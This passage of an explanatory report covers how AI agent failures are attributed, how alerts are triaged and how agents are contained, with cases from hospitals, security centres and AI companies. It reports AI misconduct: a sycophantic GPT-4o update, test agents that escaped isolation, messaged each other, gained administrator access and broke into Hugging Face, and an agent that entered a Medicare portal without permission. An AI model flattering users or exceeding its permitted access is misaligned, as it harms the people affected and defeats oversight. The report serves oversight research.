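| Who&When Pro, 300 text cases | Three newer models, whole log at once | 67–72% | 68–72% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text cases | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Newer models given the whole log are hardly better than GPT-4o at identifying the step that caused the failure, so most of the improvement on Who&When comes from the method built around the model.

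### Why some scores are too high

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro partly because of how its makers built it. According to *ReCast* (2026), they inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, which is an advantage over labels that experts inferred afterwards. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the single-agent runs as nearly solved.

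But inserted errors can leave traces that natural ones do not. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs, from an agent that plays text games. In almost all of them, the agent's reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these labels scored at least as well. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, those models lost 31 to 99 percentage points of accuracy, while models without this training lost at most nine. On another benchmark, a simple program that used only the words of the current turn found 65.7% of inserted errors but 20% of natural ones.

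There may also be no single step that caused the failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failures of customer service agents to look for a step after which success was impossible. They found one in only 66 cases (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. Labels for such failures mark the step where the agent gave up, usually the last one. As a result, a rule that always names the last step matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs.

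Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that you can't tell from a finished transcript whether an event caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They want any claim that an earlier event caused an agent to fail to be backed by a replay without that event, or by a method that others have validated against such replays. That standard seems right for a final finding, but too strict for deciding where to look first.

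### Using an automated explanation

An explanation that identifies the wrong step nearly half the time can still save a reviewer some reading. On Who&When, DeFA came within three steps of the right one in 69% to 72% of cases. Newer models given the whole log did so in 61% to 73%, so DeFA's more elaborate method adds little for this purpose. Both results make the models look more precise than they are, because about two thirds of the logs have at most ten steps, and a seven-step window covers most of a log that short.

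An engineer can also use the explanation to choose what to replay. If it identifies the step where the agent read "Footwear" as the cause, the engineer can correct that word and run the order again. Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses to revise an agent's written instructions, and its accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the same process ran without the diagnoses. Not every diagnosis had to be right, because the later tasks tested the revised instructions.

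Totals over many failures may be more reliable than individual verdicts. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried had poor accuracy on single cases, but they correctly identified which agent in one system caused the most failures. However, errors cancel out only if they are fairly random. A model that tends to blame early steps will also skew the totals, so the shop should compare a sample of the model's verdicts with replays.

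None of this justifies closing a case, blaming an employee or permanently changing the agent based on an automated explanation alone. Some causes aren't in the trajectory. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs of agents using tools and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Similarly, in the coat refund case, a model that must name a step might pick the payment or the order lookup, but the mistake was an edit to the catalogue, which the agent's log doesn't contain.

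## What makes a signal actionable and not noise

The wrong category behind the coat refund was easy to correct, and the shop knew which other refunds to check. With many alerts, staff investigate, change nothing, and start calling the alerts noise. They may be describing any of three different faults: the reading was due to chance, something changed harmlessly, or the problem is real but nobody who sees the alert can act on it.

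### One definition, three alerts

A signal is actionable if it can change a decision that someone has the authority and time to make. The same signal can be actionable for a minor decision but noise for a drastic one. Suppose a shop checks 200 of its AI agent's refunds by hand each day and usually finds four errors, but on Tuesday it finds eight by chance alone. That count is about 4.7 times as likely if the error rate has doubled, so if the shop put the chance of a doubling at 1% that morning, it should now put it at about 4.5%. This is no reason to switch off the agent, but it may be a reason to check 800 refunds on Wednesday instead of 200.

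The second alert goes off on the first day of the shoe promotion, when unchecked refunds jump. The change is real, so more data won't help. A reviewer who knows about the promotion will leave the agent alone, but one who doesn't might remove the refund tool and stop thousands of correct refunds. Because the alert can change a decision for the worse, the definition must also require that acting on the signal does more good than harm. This alert needs context, such as a link to the shop's record of promotions.

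The third alert arrives at 3 a.m., when the agent starts paying refunds to accounts opened an hour earlier. The engineer on duty understands the problem but doesn't have permission to remove the refund tool, and the manager who does is asleep. By 9 a.m. the agent has handled another 2,500 requests. Nobody on duty had the authority to act, so a better detector would not have helped. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents got serious cases to reviewers within 30 minutes, but that speed is useful only if the reviewers are allowed to act.

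### Why most alerts about rare errors are false

Even with good context and full authority, staff may face far more false alerts than true ones. Suppose one of the shop's 10,000 daily requests leads to a serious error, such as the agent sending a customer someone else's name and address. A detector catches 99% of these errors and falsely flags 1% of all other requests. On an average day it flags

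1 × 0.99 = 0.99 serious errors and 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 harmless requests,

so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 0.99 / 100.98, or about 1%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applies the same numbers to a medical test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Most people wrongly guess that a positive result from a "99% accurate" test means they are probably ill, because they forget the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

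Reducing false flags would improve the detector's precision much more than catching more of the serious errors. If it falsely flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, its precision would be about 9%, and at 0.01% it would be about 50%. Catching every serious error without reducing false flags would raise precision only to 1%.

Axelsson's main example is a small computer network with 100,000 events and two attempted intrusions a day. For two thirds of alarms to be real, a detector that catches every intrusion can raise a false alarm on at most one harmless event in 100,000. At one in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expects that people would then stop caring about the alarms. He thinks operators lose faith even when only half the alarms are false, but he concedes that nobody had tested this in computer security. He relies instead on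 studies of other workplaces, such as power stations, paper mills and large ships.

A limit on false alarms over time, like the one for the shop's cumulative sum, doesn't determine precision either, because precision also depends on how often real changes occur.

A detector can be informative even when most of its flags are false alarms. Before the detector runs, each request has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious error. A flag raises that chance to about one in 100, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about one in a million. Whether a one in 100 chance justifies a review depends on how much time and money the review takes.

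### When a 1% chance is worth a review

Suppose a review costs $20 and prevents a loss of $5,000 if the error is real. The agent has to hold the message until the review is over, because a review afterwards prevents nothing. If *p* is the probability that an alert is correct, a review pays when

*p* × $5,000 > $20, or *p* > 20 / 5,000 = 0.4%.

The alerts are therefore worth reviewing at a precision of 1%, even though 99 in 100 are false. The shop would spend about $2,020 a day on 101 reviews and prevent about $4,950 in losses. Reviewing all 10,000 requests would cost $200,000 and prevent about $5,000 in losses.

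Both figures in the rule are easy to get wrong. The $20 should include the cost of annoying customers whose harmless messages the agent delayed. The $5,000 is right only if the reviewer recognises every real error. If reviewers recognise only a share *r* of the real errors, the threshold rises to 0.4% / *r*, and at a precision of 1% the reviews lose money once *r* falls below about 40%. Someone who has just dismissed 99 false alerts in a row may well miss the next real one, so applying the rule without allowing for fatigue can create a workload that lowers *r* until the reviews lose money.

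Suppose also that staff have time for only 40 such reviews a day. They can no longer review every alert above 0.4%, so the result depends on which alerts they choose. In the table, the 40 most suspicious alerts contain, on average, 0.7 of the day's 0.99 detectable errors.

| What staff review | Reviews a day | Serious errors caught a day | Net saving a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 101 | 0.99 | about $2,930 |
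| 40 alerts at random, or the first 40 | 40 | 0.39 | about $1,160 |
| The 40 most suspicious alerts | 40 | 0.70 | about $2,700 |

The limit costs the shop about $230 a day with a good ranking, but about $1,770 without one, because staff then miss three in five serious errors. The effective threshold is now the probability of the 40th alert on each day's list. If losses differ between alerts, staff should rank them by probability times loss, so that a 0.5% chance of losing $20,000 comes before a 1% chance of losing $5,000.

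The other 61 alerts have an average probability of just under 0.5%, so they are only just worth reviewing at $20 each. If a better ranking lowered that average to 0.2%, the shop should ignore them even with unlimited staff. A shop that looks only at overall precision would miss this, because the average for all 101 alerts would still be 1%.

Staff should not make time for more reviews by cutting the 200 random hand checks, which can find errors that the detector never flags.

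### Alert burden in hospitals

Some of the best measurements of alert burden come from hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

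The model's 12% precision, which may be tolerable for a deadly illness, overstates its usefulness because many of the correct alerts came too late to matter. Only 183 of the correctly flagged patients, or 2.6% of all patients flagged, had not received timely antibiotics. These are the patients whose treatment an alert could most obviously have changed. Doctors were already treating most of the other correctly flagged patients.

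Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what counts as a correct alert. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own, more favourable analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins, based on billing codes. He considered that definition too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

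Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Precision was then 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version as of August 2025.

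The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the model warned of only about 42% of all cases.

Precision also varied with the false-positive rate, not just the base rate. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth in Cleveland, yet precision was lower (13% against 20%) because the model falsely flagged 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis and only 4% of MetroHealth's. A supplier's figure for precision is therefore a poor guide to the precision a new customer will get.

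The answer also depends on what people count. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cause dozens of alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found a precision of 14.5% per hospital stay but only about 4% per score, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours, but only four to eight if they counted sepsis at any later point in the stay. The longer period makes sense for deciding whom to put on a watch list, but much less sense for deciding whom to treat tonight.

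These studies measure how many alerts hospitals would receive, but not whether nurses and doctors stopped paying attention to them. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the new model saves lives. Their definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a culture, and an alert may prompt those orders. That would make some alerts look more accurate than they were, although the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new model arrived.

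### What security analysts call a false alarm

Large organisations have security operations centres, where analysts decide which alerts deserve a response. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. One survey participant reported that 1 in 100 alerts was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200. Fourteen of the 20 survey participants agreed that their tools often raise false alarms.

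The analysts interviewed called many of these alarms "benign triggers", meaning that the tool correctly detected what it was designed to detect, but there was a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, one client sells furniture, and an alarm went off whenever somebody bought a drop table, because "drop table" is also a command that attackers use to delete data. In another centre, analysts investigated a flood of unusual network traffic and discovered that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

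This distinction may explain why an earlier study found that analysts don't consider false positives a serious problem, while most of those in the survey complained of them. Someone who thinks of a benign trigger as the tool working properly will report few false positives, even if such alarms take up most of the day. A list of planned changes might remove the shop's benign triggers, but a more accurate detector would not.

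Incentives add to the burden. Some centres monitor other companies' networks under contract, and one engineer said that most analysts were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer. An unnecessary report has little consequence for the analyst, while a missed attack could do serious damage. But the extra alarms take up the customer's attention. An analyst at another contractor said his team had no authority to shut down communications on a client's network, so it could only notify the client and wait.

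Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection system found the attackers' malware, and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that mistrust of earlier alarms may explain both decisions.

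The study is better evidence of what kinds of problems exist than of how common they are, because managers chose many of the participants and five of the seven centres were in the UK.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC) real alarms from that centre. The employees correctly judged whether there was a true security problem in 83% of cases, but could rarely give a correct justification. The sample is tiny, and the 83% figure doesn't show how many real attacks they would miss. Still, the result suggests that experienced people can be right about an alarm without being able to explain why.

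All this evidence comes from hospitals and security centres. Reviewers of AI agents probably face similar base rates, but Rao and colleagues list the right balance between automated monitoring and human checks as an open question.

### Google's error budgets

Teams can reduce useless alerts by deciding in advance how much failure is acceptable. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter from its workbook for engineers, starts with a service level objective (SLO), a target such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. If the refund agent had this target for technical failures, such as requests that get no reply, it could fail on up to 300 of its 300,000 requests in 30 days.

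A simple rule would send an alert whenever more than 0.1% of requests fail over ten minutes. Google's engineers point out that this could send 144 alerts a day to a service that still meets its target. Their preferred rules use the burn rate, which is the current failure rate divided by the rate that would use up the budget exactly on time. A burn rate of 1 uses the budget in 30 days, and a burn rate of 10 uses it in three. To find the burn rate that would use a given share of the budget in a given window:

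burn rate = share of budget × 30 days / length of window.

Using 2% of the budget in one hour means a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 hours / 1 hour = 14.4. Google's suggested starting points include these:

| Budget used | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Failures at the shop | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 6 | Page someone at once |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 15 | Page someone at once |
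| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 30 | Open a ticket for working hours |

An alert goes off only if the burn rate is too high in both windows. The long window shows that the problem has used a meaningful part of the budget, and the short window shows that it is still happening. For example, if 15% of requests fail for ten minutes, the long window crosses its threshold after about five minutes, triggering an alert. The alert stops five minutes after the failures do. With the long window alone, it would continue for an hour, and engineers might keep looking for a fault that had already ended.

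The last column brings this method closest to the definition of an actionable signal. An engineer gets up at night only if waiting until morning would use up too much of the budget. The budget therefore makes explicit a compromise that nobody can avoid. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* explains that nobody can have perfect precision, catch every problem and detect it immediately without getting too many alerts to handle.

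The method suits frequent events with immediate results. At about 417 requests an hour, the shop gets only about 35 in five minutes, so a single failure crosses the short window's threshold. For a service with ten requests an hour, one failure uses almost 14% of the monthly budget and pages someone immediately. Google suggests sending low-traffic services artificial requests or grouping them with other services.

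Burn-rate alerting works poorly for wrong refunds, because the shop doesn't learn about them within the hour and its target would have to be much looser. If the shop accepted 10% wrong decisions, a burn rate of 14.4 would require 144% of decisions to be wrong, so the first alert in the table could never go off. The budget also counts every failure equally, whether the customer waited too long for a reply or received a stranger's address, so the shop should handle serious errors separately.

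### What filters can hide

Three common filters reduce the number of alerts. Persistence means waiting until a condition has lasted for some time before sending an alert. Grouping means combining related events into one alert or one measurement. Corroboration means requiring a second signal that supports the first.

Requiring a deviation to persist before an alert goes off filters out brief fluctuations, but it can miss a fault that comes and goes. In Google's example, a service fails completely for five minutes in every ten, so a rule that requires ten minutes of continuous failure never triggers an alert, although each burst uses almost 12% of the monthly error budget. The requirement also delays alerts about severe failures. If the rule requires a full hour of failure, a total outage uses about 140% of the budget before the alert goes off.

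If one broken product record causes 50 bad refunds, grouping can reduce 50 alerts to one. But suppose 1% of customers write in Portuguese and the agent starts getting all their requests wrong. If the shop combines all languages into one error rate, that rate rises only from 2% to about 3%, and the running total from the hand checks would take about three weeks to detect the change. Grouping alerts over time can also delay detection. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silences a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one. It greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low. Under such a rule, a patient who suddenly got worse would not set off a second alert until the eight hours were up.

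Corroboration looks the most powerful in theory, but its benefit depends on how independent the detectors' mistakes are. If the shop had two detectors like the one above and their mistakes were independent, requiring both to agree would cut false alerts from 100 a day to one and still catch 98% of serious errors. Precision would rise from 1% to about 50%. But detectors that read the same records tend to make the same mistakes. If the second detector also flagged half of the first one's false alerts, 50 would remain, and precision would be only about 2%.

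Requiring signals to agree also misses any problem that only one of them can detect. For example, when the shop stops accepting worn shoes, hand checks can detect the problem but input signals cannot, so a rule that required both would never trigger.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

While preparing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's impressions. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its standard evaluations generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

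OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

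The favourable results could rule out many faults in OpenAI's update, but they were weaker evidence against sycophancy than they seemed. The update's training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward, and the A/B tests also relied partly on such ratings. People often enjoy agreement, so a sycophantic model would probably do well on both. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy.

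An invented calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault in behaviour that the metrics can't see well. The metrics look good for 90% of faulty updates and 95% of sound ones, while testers express unease about 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. Multiplying the odds gives

(5 / 95) × (0.90 / 0.95) × (0.60 / 0.20) ≈ 0.15,

which is a probability of about 13%. The good metrics barely changed the odds, and the testers' unease tripled them. The update is still probably fine. But by the same cost rule as before, a delay that would uncover the fault is worthwhile if a bad launch would do more than about eight times as much harm as the delay.

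The best defence of OpenAI's decision is that hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of uneasy testers, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. If testers feel uneasy about nearly every update, their unease does little to distinguish bad updates from good ones, and a company that always acted on it would release very few updates.

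This is a good argument against giving every tester a veto, but OpenAI also had less drastic options than cancelling the launch. The testers could have collected the conversations that bothered them. Engineers could then have written a few dozen similar ones, such as a user announcing a reckless plan, and compared how often the old and new versions approved of the user's plan. The company could also have limited the update to a small group for longer. The right response to a vague suspicion is usually to test it. The example of the security analysts who judged alarms correctly but couldn't justify their answers suggests that requiring a precise explanation first would be too strict.

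Weak qualitative evidence should count most when the existing metrics would look good whether or not the suspected fault was there. By contrast, if a tester suspected that the new model was worse at arithmetic and a large arithmetic test showed no decline, OpenAI could reasonably trust the test. Weak evidence should also count for more if several people independently noticed the same thing, and if the harm would be hard to undo. For example, OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but it could not take back advice that someone had already followed.

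OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems of behaviour, including personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even if it has only indirect measurements or qualitative signals and the A/B tests look good. It is still unclear how much concern from testers should be enough to block a launch. Companies could learn this by having testers record their concerns before each launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards, but the evidence would accumulate slowly. GPT-4o received only five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year, far too few to establish how often its testers' instincts were right.

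## From an alert to a governance review

It is best to decide how much concern should block a launch before anyone has a launch date to defend. A trigger applies the same principle to alerts by setting in advance who must do what, and by when.

### Writing a trigger

The shop could write this trigger for refunds paid without a policy check.

| Part | The shop's text |
|---|---|
| Signal | Share of refunds that the agent paid without a policy check for that order, leaving out products in a recorded promotion |
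| Threshold | More than 10% (3% is usual) |
| Duration | Over the past hour, and also over the past 15 minutes |
| Severity | High, because the shop can rarely get the money back |
| Owner | The engineer on duty, by name, with the refunds manager as substitute |
| Deadlines | Answer within 15 minutes; hold a governance review within two working days |
| Permitted responses | The engineer may put refunds on hold or remove the refund tool without asking anyone. If nobody answers in time, software puts refunds on hold. Only the refunds manager may lift a hold |

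If half of the 10,000 daily requests end in a refund, the agent pays about 208 refunds an hour, of which about six normally lack a check. The trigger requires at least 21 unchecked refunds in an hour. If unchecked refunds occur independently, that would happen by chance about once in 40 years. As in Google's rules, the shorter window stops the alert soon after the problem ends.

The list of permitted responses is the part most easily left out, and it gives the engineer on duty the authority she lacked in the earlier 3 a.m. example.

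### One night at the shop

Suppose the policy service starts failing on half of all orders, and the agent pays those customers anyway.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The fault begins |
| 02:19 | The share of unchecked refunds over the past hour passes 10%, and software pages the engineer on duty |
| 02:26 | She answers, opens the traces and sees that the policy tool is timing out. The shop has no promotion running |
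| 02:34 | She puts new refunds on hold |
| 03:05 | She restarts the policy service, and the checks work again |
| 08:30 | The refunds manager lifts the hold |
| Two days later | The governance review meets |

If the engineer had slept through the page, software would have imposed the same hold at 02:34. By then the agent had paid about 42 unchecked refunds, and staff later found that eight of them were wrong.

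Restarting the policy service was an engineering repair, which gets a system working again. The hold was a restriction, which limits the harm while people look for the cause. It would have been an automatic restriction if software had imposed it. Neither action resolved whether an agent that cannot reach the policy should be allowed to pay customers, which only the refunds manager and the owner of the refund policy can decide. They have little reason to hurry after 03:05, since everything works, so the trigger makes the review compulsory even if an engineer has already fixed the fault.

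### What the review examines and who can overrule it

The reviewers should start by finding out how far the problem went. They might look through the 3% of refunds that usually go unchecked and discover that the agent has always paid when the policy tool was slow, so the fault that night only made an existing problem more common. They should also ask whether the alert came early enough, whether the hold did more good than harm, and whether anyone outside the shop needs to know.

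The hold in this example delayed about 1,240 refunds until morning. Only about 110 would have waited if the engineer had been able to lift the hold after her repair. The reviewers could let the engineer on duty lift a hold once 50 test orders have all received a policy check.

Lowering the threshold to 7% is less attractive. The alert would have come about four minutes earlier and prevented about seven unchecked refunds, but the rate would exceed 7% by chance alone in about 18 hours a year, and each time the alert would wake somebody up. A better remedy is to make the payment program refuse any refund without a recorded check, unless a promotion covers it. With that block in place, a 10% threshold would be far too lenient, because a single unchecked payment would mean the block had failed.

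The written record might read: "The agent keeps its refund tool. Engineers will add the block to the payment program by the 20th. Until then the threshold stays at 10%. The engineer on duty may lift a hold after 50 successful tests. The refunds manager will check the results in a month." It should also include the evidence the reviewers had, the options they rejected and any dissent, so a later reviewer can tell a bad decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly.

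If reviews follow only from alerts, they will tend to raise thresholds over time, because reviewers remember the false alarms but not the faults that triggered no alert. The shop can counter this by bringing wrong refunds found in the random hand checks to each review and asking which trigger should have caught them.

Someone senior to the refunds manager will usually be able to overrule the review. The shop can't prevent that, but it can require the reason in writing, with a copy to an auditor who doesn't work for either of them. It also makes sense to let many people restrict the agent but only a few restore it, because an unnecessary hold usually does less harm than a fault left running. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, US bank regulators called for "effective challenge" of a bank's models, which they said depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. An engineer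 whose bonus depends on the agent's uptime may have the competence and influence to challenge the agent, but not the incentive.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses safeguards and makes recommendations to company leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. Because the leaders make the decisions, the board committee is the main internal check on them when they want to go ahead.

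### MI9's four containment levels

Under the shop's trigger, the engineer can choose between two restrictions. MI9, the Barclays framework for controlling agents while they run, has four levels of restriction. The right-hand columns show how these apply to the refund agent.

| Level | What MI9 does | For the refund agent | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Records more, and asks people to approve high-risk decisions | It keeps working, but staff approve large refunds | Small wrong refunds continue |
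| Planning intervention | Lets the agent finish its current task but blocks new plans and goals until someone has reviewed it | It finishes the conversations it has begun | One of those conversations may be the problem |
| Tool restriction | Takes away some tools or replaces them with read-only versions | It can look up orders but cannot pay | Customers wait |
| Execution isolation | Moves the agent to a copy of its environment, where tools return realistic but fake responses | It "pays" refunds, but no money moves | It tells real customers that their money is on its way |

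Isolation suits an agent that works out of public view, because investigators can watch what it would have done. An agent in the middle of a conversation has to hand the customer to a person before it is isolated. Not every agent should go through the levels in order. For the shop, removing the payment tool protects more money than blocking new plans, and it may disturb customers less.

Wang and colleagues designed the levels because stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause harm. A trading agent that stops halfway through a pair of trades may leave the bank exposed to a loss that the second trade was meant to cover. Blocking an agent that oversees risk could leave a trading desk unsupervised. If the refund agent stops after paying a customer but before recording the payment, staff might pay the customer again. MI9 therefore terminates an agent only for critical violations that the four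 levels have failed to contain.

A controller combines the warnings from MI9's detectors and picks a level of response, which is stricter for agents with more autonomy. If an agent has started others, the controller may have to restrict those too, because the first agent could otherwise get round a restriction by delegating. Wang and colleagues leave the details to each organisation, but they suggest a formula that picks the most probable level given the agent's risk tier, the context and the policy. That level may not have the lowest expected loss. If there is a 60% chance that extra monitoring is enough and a 40% chance that the agent is leaking customer data, the formula would pick monitoring, although cutting the agent off is probably safer.

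### Acting before anyone has looked

Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that software should be able to restrict agents by itself, because an agent's tools, dependencies and reasoning can all change between scheduled reviews. They add that human judgement is too slow for agents and does not scale beyond a handful of connected ones. In their design, a bank's inventory of agents controls which agents may run. If an agent fails validation, software immediately blocks it and every agent that relies on it.

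In the simulation of 17 agents, one agent failed a test, which blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. The software was programmed to do this, so the result doesn't show that blocking those six was wise. If the failed test was a false alarm, the bank has stopped seven healthy agents, perhaps in the middle of a task.

Both groups accept part of the other's case. Narayanan and Nagaraj use a two-stage response so that no single drift reading triggers an irreversible action, and MI9 can revoke a running agent's access to tools. The groups still disagree about which restrictions software should impose without human approval. The answer depends mainly on how much harm accumulates before a person can respond.

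For the refund agent, the harm is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose a fault like the one above makes the agent pay 26 unchecked refunds in 15 minutes, a fifth of them are wrong, and each wrong one costs $60. Waiting 15 minutes for the engineer then costs about $312 if the alert is real. A hold delays 52 refunds in the same period, and if each delay costs the shop $1 in goodwill, the hold costs $52 either way. With *p* as the chance that the alert is real, an immediate hold pays when

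*p* × $312 > $52, or *p* > about 17%.

An automatic hold is therefore sensible even if most alerts are false. The same calculation would give a very different result for a trading agent, whose interruption could cost far more than $52, or for any action the bank could not undo.

Engineers can also make stopping an agent less disruptive. If the agent handles each order in small steps that either finish completely or change nothing, software can stop it between steps without leaving a payment half recorded. Under a rule OpenAI has adopted since July, safety, security and research staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert. Pausing by default suits research tests well because no customer is waiting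 for the result.

### The Hugging Face attack: three early warnings

OpenAI adopted that rule after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July 2026, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's report lists several signals, three of which came before the attack.

| Date | Signal | Who had it | What they did |
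|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were leaving messages for one another on an internal server, and some had reached the internet without permission | An internal team | In early July the leaders of incident response still did not know about the messages |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call responders, who traced the scan to the test and found the messages | They advised that the test could continue |
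| 5 July | A monitoring alert followed the server's failure | Incident responders, who found that someone had gained administrator access | They took the server offline and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | The public | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI's security staff | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
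| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | They established that they were investigating the same attack |

The responders on 27 June had the most useful context. They knew that agents in the test were communicating and using the server to reach other parts of the network, yet they advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later, the company's engineers closed the weaknesses they had found and told the server software's developer about them. The tests restarted two days after the alert, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

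A trigger could have required someone outside the testing team to approve any restart after an agent had gained administrator access. That would have forced a review between 5 and 7 July. The review might not have prevented the attack, since the reviewers could have judged the repairs sufficient, and the agents then used a weakness nobody knew about. But the reviewers would have had to ask what the agents had been doing on the server, which would probably have alerted people with authority to stop the tests to the messages.

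Hugging Face, the victim, cut off the attackers on 13 July, six days before the alert that started OpenAI's investigation, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. From 16 July, each company had part of the evidence needed to explain the incident. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of OpenAI's server and an outside account that the agents had used, while OpenAI had the records of the agents.

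OpenAI's report dates its first contact to 17 July, but a timeline from the company's August conference talk, copied in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists it under 16 July. At that point, OpenAI was asking about its own data and did not yet suspect its agents. The companies made the connection only when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Two of the credentials matched. OpenAI made the incident public the next day.

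OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also claims that its present monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company tested the claim on an attack it had already studied. An earlier alert would not have been enough by itself, because OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the attack and let the test continue. Three changes address that failure more directly: the new 30-minute rule, the planned list of behaviours that require escalation, and the clearer rights to pause a test or approve its restart.

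Outsiders know little about why the June responders decided as they did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, for an independent analysis of only the events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the advice of 27 June and the repair of 5 July.

### The Medicare portal: 92 days

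In the second case, no alert is known to have reached anyone at the time. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November allow the delay to be divided into three parts. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and use Australian time.

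| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Total | | 92 |

During the first stage, OpenAI's records contained the evidence, but nobody had recognised it. The company found the access while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. Monitoring the agent as it worked could have prevented most of this 54-day delay.

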